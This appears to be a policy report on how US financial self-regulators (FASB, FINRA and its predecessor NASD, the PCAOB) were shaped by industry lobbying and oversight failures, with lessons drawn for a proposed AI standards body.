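| Cost of one option | $30 − $30 = $0 | $12 |
| Cost of two million options | $0 | $24 million |
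| Expense in each of four years | $0 | $6 million |
| Annual profit before tax | $50 million | $44 million |

The fair-value method lowers this company's reported profit by 12%, though its cash and business are the same. A start-up that paid its staff largely in options could go from reporting a profit to reporting a loss.

The FASB proposed in June 1993 that companies record the fair value of stock options as an expense. It had already received more than 500 letters, and opposition then grew much stronger. Silicon Valley employees held rallies, and the six largest accounting firms wrote jointly to object. In November, Senator Joe Lieberman called the FASB's process a sham and asked the SEC to stop the project, citing a letter from ten national associations (*Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options*, 1993).

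On 3 May 1994 the Senate passed two non-binding resolutions. Lieberman's, which urged the FASB to keep the existing treatment of options, passed by 88 votes to 9 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). Carl Levin's, on protecting accounting principles, passed by 94 to 2 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*). Ten days later the FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford (1994), wrote to Levin that the board was "especially heartened" by the vote on his resolution. But most senators had voted for both resolutions, so they had also urged the board to reach a particular decision.

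Levitt had supported the FASB, but he now advised it not to risk its future by insisting on the expense. It backed down late in 1994, without the SEC having formally overruled it. The standard it issued in October 1995 required companies only to disclose the fair value of their options, though it encouraged them to record the expense. According to the SEC Historical Society's *“Worthless” Stock Options*, Levitt came to regret his advice, fearing that it had invited more meddling by Congress. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, later reported a common view that the retreat had encouraged executives to push up their companies' share prices by any means available.

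After the scandals of 2001 and 2002, the FASB again proposed that companies record stock options as an expense. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives, pending a study of the economic effects. That same day four senators from both parties introduced a resolution to protect the board's independence, as CFO reported. The bill got no further, largely because Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it, according to Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004). At a 2006 hearing on *Stock Options Backdating*, Shelby recalled "an intense lobbying campaign" against the FASB. The board issued its final standard in December 2004, and companies have recorded the expense ever since.

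By 2004 the FASB had the support fee, so companies could not threaten its income. But it also had a firm ally at the SEC and another chairing the Senate committee, and several companies had started to record the expense voluntarily. The fee probably helped, but it would not have stopped the House bill if the Senate had passed it.

### Fair value in the banking crisis

In 2008 and 2009, banks fought the FASB over fair-value accounting, which records an asset at its current market price instead of the price the owner paid. As the market for mortgage securities collapsed, banks had to report very large losses on securities that many of them planned to keep. They argued that prices in a panic were far below what the securities would eventually pay, and that reporting such losses made the panic worse by reducing the capital they held to meet regulators' requirements.

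The bank rescue law of October 2008 restated the SEC's power to suspend the fair-value standard and ordered the agency to study the standard. In December the SEC advised against suspension. It concluded that fair-value accounting had not played a meaningful part in that year's bank failures, which it blamed on bad loans and a loss of confidence.

At a House subcommittee hearing on 12 March 2009, members of both parties told the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that they would legislate if the board did not act quickly. Herz agreed to produce new guidance in three weeks. The board gave the public about two weeks to comment and voted on 2 April.

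One change gave companies more room to disregard prices from forced sales in inactive markets. Another, passed by three votes to two, changed where banks reported losses. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a bond, now expected to get back only $90, and saw the market price fall to $60. Under the old rule, a bank that had to treat the fall as lasting deducted the full $40 from its profits. Under the new rule, a bank that did not intend to sell the bond, and probably would not have to, deducted only the $10 it expected to lose from non-payment and reported the other $30 elsewhere in its accounts.

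The argument about panics was serious, and economists still disagree about it. But bank regulators set capital requirements and could have relaxed them without changing the profits banks reported to investors.

### Who used the override

In all three disputes, companies went to public officials to defeat a private rule stricter than the one they preferred. At the FASB, the industry was often the party asking for a public override, even though people usually justify such overrides as protection against capture. The SEC formally overruled the board on oil and gas, and the board itself changed course under threat on stock options and bank losses.

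These are the best-known disputes, so they make this look more common than it was. The FASB issued 163 standards between 1973 and 2007, and the SEC said it rarely refused to accept one. But nobody can count the proposals the board softened in advance to avoid a dispute. Officials also used their power to strengthen the board, and each time it mattered who held the relevant office. Levitt stopped the attempt to take over the foundation in 1996, and the SEC supported the options standard in 2004.

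Supporters of intervention reply that elected bodies are entitled to the last word, because accounting rules can affect employment, lending and competition, and nobody elected the FASB. According to McCormick's *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* (1993), Lieberman conceded that the board's approach to stock options might be defensible "as a matter of abstract accounting theory" but thought it needlessly disruptive for job creation and competitiveness. The board does not claim to weigh such effects, and its current chair, Richard Jones, says it has "one role and one role only", financial reporting for the capital markets. On this view, another body has to consider the wider effects, and Congress is the obvious choice.

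The reply is right about who should have the final say, but it doesn't justify everything Congress did. If Congress wants to help start-ups, it can subsidise them openly and leave investors with accurate accounts. It can also change an accounting rule by law, which lets voters see who supported the change. It passed no such law in 1994 or 2009. The board gave way to a non-binding resolution in the first case and to warnings at a hearing in the second, so no legislator had to take responsibility for the resulting rule. The SEC's 1978 decision, whatever its merits, was at least formal and gave published reasons.

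An AI standards body with a supervising agency would give developers a similar second chance. A company that failed to stop a strict testing rule inside the body could lobby the agency, then the White House or Congress. In 2026, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia reportedly helped stall the executive order on AI standards, even though they had no formal procedure to use. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons would make such lobbying easier to see, but it would do little about private advice like Levitt's to the FASB.

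### Ramanna's research on who shapes the rules

The accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna argues that accounting is a "thin political market", in which corporate managers have most of the relevant expertise and a strong interest in the result, while the general public has little of either. Managers can therefore shape rules with little resistance. In a 2008 study of accounting rules for mergers, he found that firms opposing an FASB proposal were linked through campaign contributions to the members of Congress who were pressing the board to drop it.

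*Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) examines whether the careers and political affiliations of FASB members and SEC commissioners predicted the kind of standards the FASB proposed. It covers all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served between 1973 and 2007.

They judged each proposal by its relevance and reliability, which accountants often have to trade against each other. Relevant information helps an investor value a company, and reliable information can be checked. The price a company paid for a building is reliable but may be decades out of date. An estimate of its current value is more relevant, but an optimistic manager can inflate it.

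To avoid relying on their own opinions, Allen and Ramanna used 908 letters that the largest auditing firms had sent the FASB about 149 proposals. They searched each letter for the first passage where the auditor said that the proposal would reduce reliability, and calculated a score:

score = 1 − (position of the word ÷ total words in the letter)

Allen and Ramanna assumed that auditors raise their greatest concerns first, so earlier complaints score higher. A complaint at the 50th word of a 1,000-word letter scores 0.95, and a letter with no such complaint scores zero. A matching score measured whether the auditor thought the proposal would increase relevance. Allen and Ramanna then used regressions to test whether the scores varied with the average background of the members in office when each proposal came out.

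Boards with more members from investment banking or investment management proposed standards that the auditors considered more relevant and less reliable. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of such members was associated with a rise in the reliability-complaint score equal to about 74% of its average, which was only 0.07 because most letters contained no complaint. Members from finance favoured fair-value methods, which partly explains the pattern. The board had no such members until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they made up just under 30% of it, or about two seats in seven.

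Other characteristics mattered less. Members who had donated to the Democratic Party seemed to favour reliability, but the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for their careers. A background in auditing made no measurable difference, although around 40% of members had one.

The main result held when two experienced research assistants, who did not know the study's purpose, also rated the proposals, and when Allen and Ramanna removed each board member from the data in turn. But finance was growing in the economy, on the board and in its standards during the same years. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that they cannot tell whether members from finance changed the rules or a more powerful financial industry secured both the appointments and the rules.

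Either explanation matters for the AI proposals, most of which rely on independent members to balance the industry. FASB members give up their former jobs, so they would pass most tests of independence, but their careers still predicted what they proposed. An AI board of people who had left the leading developers might likewise share assumptions about which risks are worth measuring, even if none of them still owned stock in those companies.

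In 2010 the FASB replaced "reliability" with "representational faithfulness" in its statement of basic principles. *The Social Value of FASB* explains Ramanna's 2022 argument that the change would eventually make financial reports worse. Executives whose pay depends on profits have reasons to overstate them, and this is easier when nobody can verify the figures.

### Pressure on the agenda and the budget since 2025

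The support fee faced a new kind of threat in July 2025. In 2023, the FASB had issued a standard that required companies to disclose much more about the income taxes they pay, including how much they pay to each country or state that receives at least 5% of the total. Investors supported it, but business groups did not. Fifteen House Republicans had asked the board to withdraw the plan because they thought it would reveal American companies' tax strategies to foreign competitors.

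House Republicans then put a provision in a spending bill that would have barred the SEC from approving the FASB's budget until the board withdrew the standard, as Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported. The FASB receives no federal money, but it cannot collect the fee without the SEC's approval, and Congress controls how the SEC may spend its own money. Earlier campaigns had each attacked a particular rule, whereas this one threatened the whole board's income. An accounting professor told the trade publication CFO Dive that it was "unprecedented". The House committee maintained that the standard did not meet the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

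The provision never became law. Jones said in November 2025 that the standard was in effect and that companies would apply it in that year's accounts. House Republicans left the threat out of their next SEC funding bill, in April 2026 (Flook and Leddy, 2026, *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*). The episode still showed that Congress could block the fee by forbidding the SEC to give its yearly approval. An AI standards body would face the same risk if its levy needed an agency's approval every year and Congress could forbid the agency to give it. A statute could protect the levy by letting the previous year's amount continue until the agency decided.

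The SEC has also tried to influence what the FASB works on. In December 2025 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, called for the board to resume bringing American standards closer to international ones, The Trusted Professional reported. The two sets of standards had diverged more than a decade earlier on leases, credit losses and other subjects, according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. KPMG's *The SEC's investor-focused agenda* notes that SEC staff have also been passing companies' questions about cryptocurrency to the FASB. Such referrals are part of the relationship the SEC described in 2003, and they leave the board to decide the standard.

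By July 2026 Jones was also planning for the likelihood that companies would be able to report twice a year instead of every quarter (Cohn 2026, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*). In August the foundation chose Hillary Salo to succeed him from July 2027 (Cohn 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*).

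## Stockbrokers: FINRA under the SEC

Unlike the FASB, which only writes standards, FINRA also inspects and punishes stockbrokers, so an industry that controlled it could weaken a rule simply by leaving it unenforced. FINRA's predecessor did roughly this in the early 1990s. The SEC's response included giving public members a majority on the predecessor's board, as Thomas now recommends for AI.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

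The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to discipline their own members. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" (Frazier 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Cato Institute). Many securities traded away from the exchanges, "over the counter", through dealers who bought and sold on their own account. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended Douglas's approach to these dealers, and in 1939 they organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

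Dealers did not at first have to join the NASD, but the Act let it bar members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers in 1983. SAFA would have neither a similar financial incentive nor a legal requirement to get developers to join.

Until 1975 the SEC had few ways to deal with an association that neglected its duties. It could end the association's registration, which would have left the market without its main regulator, or write rules of its own. That year Congress gave the SEC power to approve more of the private bodies' rules, review their disciplinary decisions more broadly and impose more practical penalties on the bodies themselves.

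In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. By Thomas's count, its board had 12 public and 10 industry governors in July 2026. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. A new fee can take effect as soon as FINRA files it with the SEC, whereas the FASB's support fee needs yearly approval.

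### How a day-trading rule took effect

FINRA rules become binding through the procedure in section 19 of the Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*). FINRA used this procedure in 2026 to replace its rule on day trading (buying and selling the same security on the same day). The old rule, in place since 2001, generally required customers who made four or more day trades within five business days in an account that allowed borrowing to keep at least $25,000 in that account.

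FINRA asked for comments on this requirement in October 2024. It received about 65, most of which favoured significantly changing or abolishing the requirement. FINRA then consulted member firms and other interested parties, and the firms urged it to adopt a different kind of rule, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing* (2026).

The new rule depends on how much risk a customer takes during the day instead of how many trades they make. Suppose a customer has $5,000 in an account and at noon buys shares that raise the required minimum to $6,000. The customer must promptly cover the $1,000 shortfall, even if they sell the shares that afternoon. A broker can also prevent the shortfall by blocking the purchase. Customers who habitually leave such shortfalls unpaid can lose the right to borrow more for up to 90 days.

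| Date | Step | Requirement under section 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | FINRA files the rule with the SEC | FINRA must explain the rule's basis and purpose |
| 14 January 2026 | The SEC publishes it | The public must have a chance to comment |
| 28 January | The SEC extends its deadline to 14 April | The SEC has 45 days from publication to act, and can take 45 more |
| 2 April | FINRA gives firms longer to adapt | The SEC invites comments on the amendment |
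| 14 April | The SEC approves the rule | The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act |
| 4 June | The rule takes effect | Firms that need more time have until October 2027 |

If the SEC had doubted the rule, it could have begun formal proceedings and taken up to 240 days from publication to decide. A rule takes effect automatically if the SEC misses its deadline, so delay favours FINRA, much as it would favour developers under OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

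The legal test also favours FINRA. The SEC must approve a proposed rule that is consistent with the Act, even if it can think of a better one. The SEC has a separate power to add to, change or delete FINRA's rules, but it seldom uses it and can do so only through its own public rulemaking procedure.

The minor rule changes that skip prior approval are mainly fees, administrative matters and interpretations of existing rules. To shorten a safety test without prior approval, an AI body under the same law would therefore probably have to present the change as an interpretation. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days, but it must then start proceedings. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it could cancel the change outright, and Courthouse News reported the loss of that power.

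The SEC described only one substantial opponent of the day-trading rule, the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators. The association argued that commission-free trading apps and social media promoters were drawing inexperienced people into risky trades, that the rule gave brokers too much discretion, and that FINRA should have gathered more evidence and published its proposal for comment before filing it. The SEC replied in its approval order, *Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026), that the law did not require earlier consultation. It agreed that the new technology had not made day trading safe, but found that the rule still protected investors and covered some risks the old one had missed.

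Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day-Trading Limit for Investors* (2026) reports that retail brokers welcomed the approval. That alone is weak evidence of capture, since many small investors had also complained that the $25,000 minimum favoured the rich. But FINRA had developed the rule with its members, and the SEC made no substantive changes to it. Staff in the SEC's trading division approved it under delegated authority.

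### A disciplinary case that lasted until 2020

FINRA's disciplinary cases can start with a routine inspection, a customer's complaint or a report from a firm. John Saad's case began with his employer. He worked in Atlanta for an insurance company and was registered with its brokerage arm. In 2006 he used forged receipts to claim expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he had not taken, and the company dismissed him.

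FINRA's enforcement staff charged Saad in 2007. A panel hears such cases, led by a professional hearing officer who usually sits with two people from the industry. Saad's panel barred him from working for any member firm. FINRA's internal appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council, upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC did so in 2010.

Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2013 the court sent the case back to the SEC because the agency had not properly considered points in his favour, including that his employer had already dismissed him. It sent the case back again in 2017, after a Supreme Court decision raised the question whether a permanent bar was a punishment or a way to protect investors. The SEC upheld the bar once more, and in 2020 the court agreed.

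These appeals protect people whom FINRA punishes, and a lawsuit by the brokerage Alpine Securities may strengthen that protection for firms facing expulsion. They protect investors much less when FINRA decides not to bring a case, because there is no penalty to review. The SEC can punish FINRA for failing to enforce the law, but only if it discovers the failure.

### The missing odd-eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Firms called market makers quoted two prices for each stock, a "bid" at which they would buy and a higher "ask" at which they would sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the spread, was a cost to investors and a source of profit for market makers.

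Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Suppose the best bid for a stock was $20 and the best ask was $20¼. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one market maker lowered its ask to $20⅛, the loss would fall to $125. Nasdaq had hundreds of market makers, and regulators relied on competition among them to narrow the spreads between bids and asks.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks from 1991 with stocks of similar price and company size on the New York and American exchanges, according to a set of Greek lecture slides on the study, *Συµπαιγνία στην αγορά NASDAQ*. For 70 of the 100, including Apple, market makers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, so the spread on those stocks could hardly ever fall below 25 cents.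 Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain the pattern, which raised the possibility that market makers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on the 27th, market makers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd-eighths, and average spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had urged market makers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads. Either way, if market makers' costs had required a 25-cent spread, those costs would not have fallen so far overnight.

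Some economists doubted there was collusion. Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed the pattern to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a favoured market maker that matches the best price available. A market maker has little reason to offer a better price if that will not win it more customers.

The SEC published its own investigation in August 1996, after its staff reviewed thousands of hours of traders' taped phone calls. It found an unwritten rule that market makers who kept their own bid and ask for a stock at least 75 cents apart should quote it only in quarter-dollar steps. Before May 1994, quotes for more than 80% of Nasdaq's main domestic stocks followed this rule. Traders who broke it received harassing calls, and other firms sometimes refused to deal with them.

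Preference trading may explain why market makers had little to gain from quoting better prices, but it does not explain why they harassed those who did. Market makers also behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices the public paid, using odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. The Justice Department found no sign that all the market makers had met and made an express agreement, and the SEC's evidence was consistent with this.

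### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known the main facts since at least June 1990, when its Trading Committee discussed the unwritten rule and the calls used to enforce it. The committee, made up largely of market makers, decided to leave the matter to a traders' association.

In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described the practice in a memo to the organisation's leaders and recommended protecting firms that offered better prices. The leaders did not investigate. When Forbes reported the harassing calls the next year, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. Its contract with the economist on one sponsored study let the NASD block publication by paying $1,000.

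Market makers were also hard to punish. Member firms were guaranteed a majority on the NASD's board. Local committees of industry members decided whether staff could bring charges, judged the cases and admitted new firms. Between 1991 and 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases against larger firms for refusing to trade at the prices they had quoted, compared with 13 in 1995, once the SEC was investigating.

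The NASD was much stricter with firms that market makers disliked. Some brokers used an automated system for small orders to trade rapidly against market makers' quotes, and the NASD prioritized enforcing that system's rules. In New York, a committee dominated by market makers held up membership applications from firms likely to trade this way and pressed for restrictions on those firms. The SEC found that the NASD had used admission criteria that its own rules did not allow, though it did not rule on whether any of these firms had broken the order system's rules.

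The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. As early as 1963, its staff had found dealers sharing customers' orders and failing to honour their quotes. In 1994 it had temporarily approved NASD rules that limited use of the small-order system. Its power to approve rules helped little with the pricing problem, because the NASD could ignore the market makers' conduct without filing anything. Two academics studying price data, not the SEC, brought the problem to public attention.

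### The settlement and later evidence

The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD had already begun some reforms on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. It gave non-industry members a majority on its board and moved regulation into a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, separate from Nasdaq. In its *Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996), the SEC provisionally approved this separation a day after the NASD filed the proposal.

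The settlement also ended industry committees' power to block charges and put professional hearing officers in charge of running disciplinary hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD promised an internal audit team that could open its own inquiries, an electronic record of every order from receipt to execution, and $100 million over five years for surveillance and enforcement.

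The SEC had also proposed its own rules requiring market makers to display customers' better-priced orders and publish any better prices they offered on private systems. These rules would make the old practice hard to sustain. Even so, Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and took this as a sign that dealers still feared retaliation after the reforms.

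In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed how its examiners had missed two huge frauds, run by Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates of deposit Stanford was selling might be fraudulent. FINRA inspected Madoff's brokerage but had no authority over the advisory business at the centre of his fraud. The committee thought examiners there had still missed chances to ask questions. The SEC had also received warnings about both men, so the failures were not unique to self-regulation.

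Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) covers every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms, though some records came from settled complaints rather than proven violations. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The data came from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register, so FINRA had disclosed much of the problem to customers without keeping many repeat offenders out of the industry.

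The register is also incomplete, because brokers can ask to have complaints deleted. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Many of the deleted complaints had evidently been useful warnings. In 2023 the SEC approved a FINRA rule requiring arbitrators to agree unanimously before removing a customer's complaint.

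Customers usually have to take disputes with their brokers to FINRA arbitration. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and can strike out names. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were about 40% more likely to be chosen than those who favoured consumers. Brokerage firms go to arbitration often and learn which arbitrators are sympathetic, while most customers go once, so the firms benefit more from the right to strike out names. An AI standards body that held open consultations could have a similar problem, since developers would attend every one.

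### Changes under way in 2026

FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times. The Exchange Act would offer little protection against such a change, because it requires at least one director to represent investors and companies that issue securities but does not require a public majority. Levitt's 1996 agreement on the FASB's trustees has the same weakness. An AI statute could avoid it by specifying the balance between public and industry members on the board.

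FINRA also appears open to outside recommendations for changing its enforcement process. Experts quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* expected firms to get more information about cases, more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperating.

The SEC may take over more of the surveillance. The agency's Rule 613 established the consolidated audit trail, which tracks trading in American shares and options. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported that the SEC proposed in November to rescind the rule because of problems with the system's governance and funding. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had earlier raised the possibility of replacing the present arrangement with direct SEC oversight of trading, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance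 Tool*.

### Too close to brokers, or too close to the SEC

Critics can cite the repeat offenders, the deleted complaints and the pricing scandal as evidence that FINRA is too close to brokers. Its defenders can reply that the scandal happened under an industry-controlled board, and that FINRA no longer owns Nasdaq. Even while censuring the NASD, the SEC accepted the usual arguments that self-regulation draws on industry expertise and saves public resources, and added that a private body can hold firms to ethical standards stricter than the law. These are good reasons to involve brokers in regulation, but they do not show that brokers need a majority on the board.

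Frazier makes the opposite criticism, that the SEC has gradually taken so much control through formal review and informal pressure that self-regulation has become "federal administration by another name". He expects the same to happen to an AI body. If it can keep a company's model off the market, courts and Congress will demand close supervision, and the resulting approvals and appeals will remove the speed that justified a private body. He would avoid this by dividing the work among several specialised private evaluators under different agencies and leaving most coercive decisions to government.

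Supporters of SEC control answer that expulsion from FINRA can end a firm's business, so a public authority should have the final say. Frazier accepts that this reason justified some of the growth in federal power. The day-trading rule also suggests that he overstates the SEC's role in writing rules. FINRA filed the rule 14 months after first requesting comments, and the SEC approved it three and a half months later. But informal pressure before a filing is harder to measure, and FINRA may sometimes drop ideas it expects the SEC to dislike.

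The two criticisms are compatible. The SEC can examine every rule that FINRA files and every penalty that a broker appeals, and still learn too late that FINRA has ignored a warning or declined to investigate a powerful member. The SEC needs inspectors who examine the market directly to find those failures. A supervising agency for frontier AI would likewise need its own access to the models and staff able to test them.

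## Auditors: from self-regulation to the PCAOB

In 1996 the SEC reformed the stockbrokers' regulator but left it in private hands. Six years later, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress took the regulation of public companies' auditors away from the accounting profession and gave it to a new body, the PCAOB. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow accounting standards and fairly present its finances. The company pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to overlook problems. An AI developer that hires its own outside evaluator creates the same conflict of interest.

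### Firms reviewing firms, 1977–2002

In the mid-1970s several well-known companies went bankrupt and others turned out to have bribed foreign officials. Congress held hearings on whether auditors needed more regulation. In response, the profession's institute, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a system of self-regulation in 1977 in consultation with the SEC. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how it worked. A 15-member AICPA board wrote the auditing standards, which the SEC accepted. Firms that audited public companies joined a special section of the AICPA, and every three years another accounting firm reviewed each member's quality controls, a process the profession called peer review.

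A five-member Public Oversight Board monitored the peer reviews on the public's behalf. Its members had good reputations, and its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had run the GAO. The board chose its own members and staff, but the accounting firms paid for it through their dues. In 1978 John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, warned Congress that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching".

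Clients evidently learned something from the reviews, since a 2005 study by Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that firms tended to gain clients after a clean review and lose them after a critical one. Reviewers sometimes criticised a sizeable firm, as Ernst & Young did when it reviewed McGladrey & Pullen in 2001. But PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) received a clean report from its 2000 review, in the same year that the SEC disclosed thousands of breaches of the independence rules at the firm.

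Punishment was the weakest part of the system. The AICPA's committees could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. If a lawsuit alleged a bad audit, one committee examined whether the firm's quality controls needed correcting, but it did not decide whether the firm was at fault. The section's heaviest penalty was expulsion, and only state boards could take away an accountant's licence. In December 2001 the section expelled a firm that had failed to make corrections it had promised after a bad review, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

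The SEC had been able to inspect the reviewers' working papers since 1982. In some years it gave an opinion in its annual report on whether peer review was effective, but it gave none in its reports for 2000 and 2001.

### The profession withholds the money

Auditors must follow independence rules, such as a ban on owning shares in the companies they audit. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether firms were obeying these rules, and the board agreed. About two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations. The board began planning its reviews of the large firms.

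On 3 May 2000 the AICPA section told the board that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, called it "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the board. The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed on a narrower set of reviews, but these never took place. By January 2002 the firms had still not handed over documents the board had requested in July 2001.

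A panel of experts had meanwhile recommended giving the board sole control of its budget, but the charter that took effect in February 2001 capped the budget at $5.2 million a year. The board told the GAO that the cap had been proposed by the AICPA and one or more of the largest firms. The SEC's chairman accepted it to get the firms to sign. The cap was more than 50% above the board's regular spending and did not apply to the agreed independence reviews, so it was less of a problem than the firms' ability to refuse to pay for, or cooperate with, an investigation they disliked. The three developers planning SAFA could refuse in the same way if they funded it voluntarily.

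### A clean report for Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Deloitte & Touche was finishing its peer review of Andersen in autumn 2001 when Enron announced that it would restate four years of accounts.

Deloitte extended its review to audits by Andersen's Houston office, which was responsible for Enron, and to Andersen's policies on the kinds of transaction that had caused the restatement. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the work. But Deloitte did not look at the Enron audits, because the profession's standards normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. At the end of 2001, around the time Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report, the most favourable kind, and the board's staff agreed with it.

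The board pointed out that a clean peer review had never guaranteed that any particular audit was sound, because a reviewer who samples a large firm's work will miss some bad audits. But the exclusion removed the audits most likely to show what was wrong with a firm, and in this case everyone involved already knew which audit to examine.

On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new regulator. The SEC had discussed the plan with the profession but not with the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted to disband. It said continuing would mislead the public and compared its decision to an auditor resigning from a client. In May the GAO described the self-regulatory system as "broken" in *Accounting Profession* (2002) and said that the SEC's oversight had also fallen short.

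### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* that July. It altered nearly every part of the old system.

| Feature | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Public Oversight Board, which chose its own members | Five full-time members whom the SEC appoints, exactly two of them accountants |
| Funding | Dues from accounting firms | Mandatory fee, mostly from public companies |
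| Reviews | Another firm, every three years | PCAOB inspectors, yearly for firms with more than 100 public clients and at least every three years for others |
| Audits in litigation | Normally excluded | Open to inspection |
| Investigations | No power to compel evidence | Firms that refuse to cooperate can lose their registration |
| Penalties | Corrective measures or expulsion from the AICPA section | Fines, suspensions and bars |
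| Standards | Written by an AICPA board | Written by the PCAOB, with SEC approval |

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation and is not legally part of the government. It is not an industry body either, because auditors do not elect its members or control its money. No member may work elsewhere or receive payments from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension. A chair who is one of the board's two accountants must have been out of practice for at least five years. The auditors' case is therefore evidence about what can replace self-regulation, and it provides little support for self-regulation itself.

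A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. As originally passed, the Act let the board fine a firm up to $2 million for each violation, or up to $15 million if the firm acted knowingly, recklessly or with repeated negligence. For those more serious violations, the board can also revoke a firm's registration or bar a person from working for any registered firm. The fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board has no financial reason to impose them. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating on internal training tests.

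The SEC must approve every PCAOB rule before it takes effect, apart from the board's initial standards. It also approves the board's budget, can increase or reduce a penalty, and can take away the board's enforcement duties. The SEC has much less power over the FASB, whose individual standards need no formal approval.

Some of the old secrecy survived. The board may publish inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. Disciplinary hearings are also private unless the board has good cause to open them and the parties consent. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that clients' choice of auditor did not respond to the PCAOB's reports as it had to peer review reports. They concluded that the public knew less about the quality of individual firms than before. Unlike the peer review reports, the PCAOB's reports gave no overall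 verdict and usually left out weaknesses in quality control. Google's plan to keep AI audit reports confidential would probably have a similar effect.

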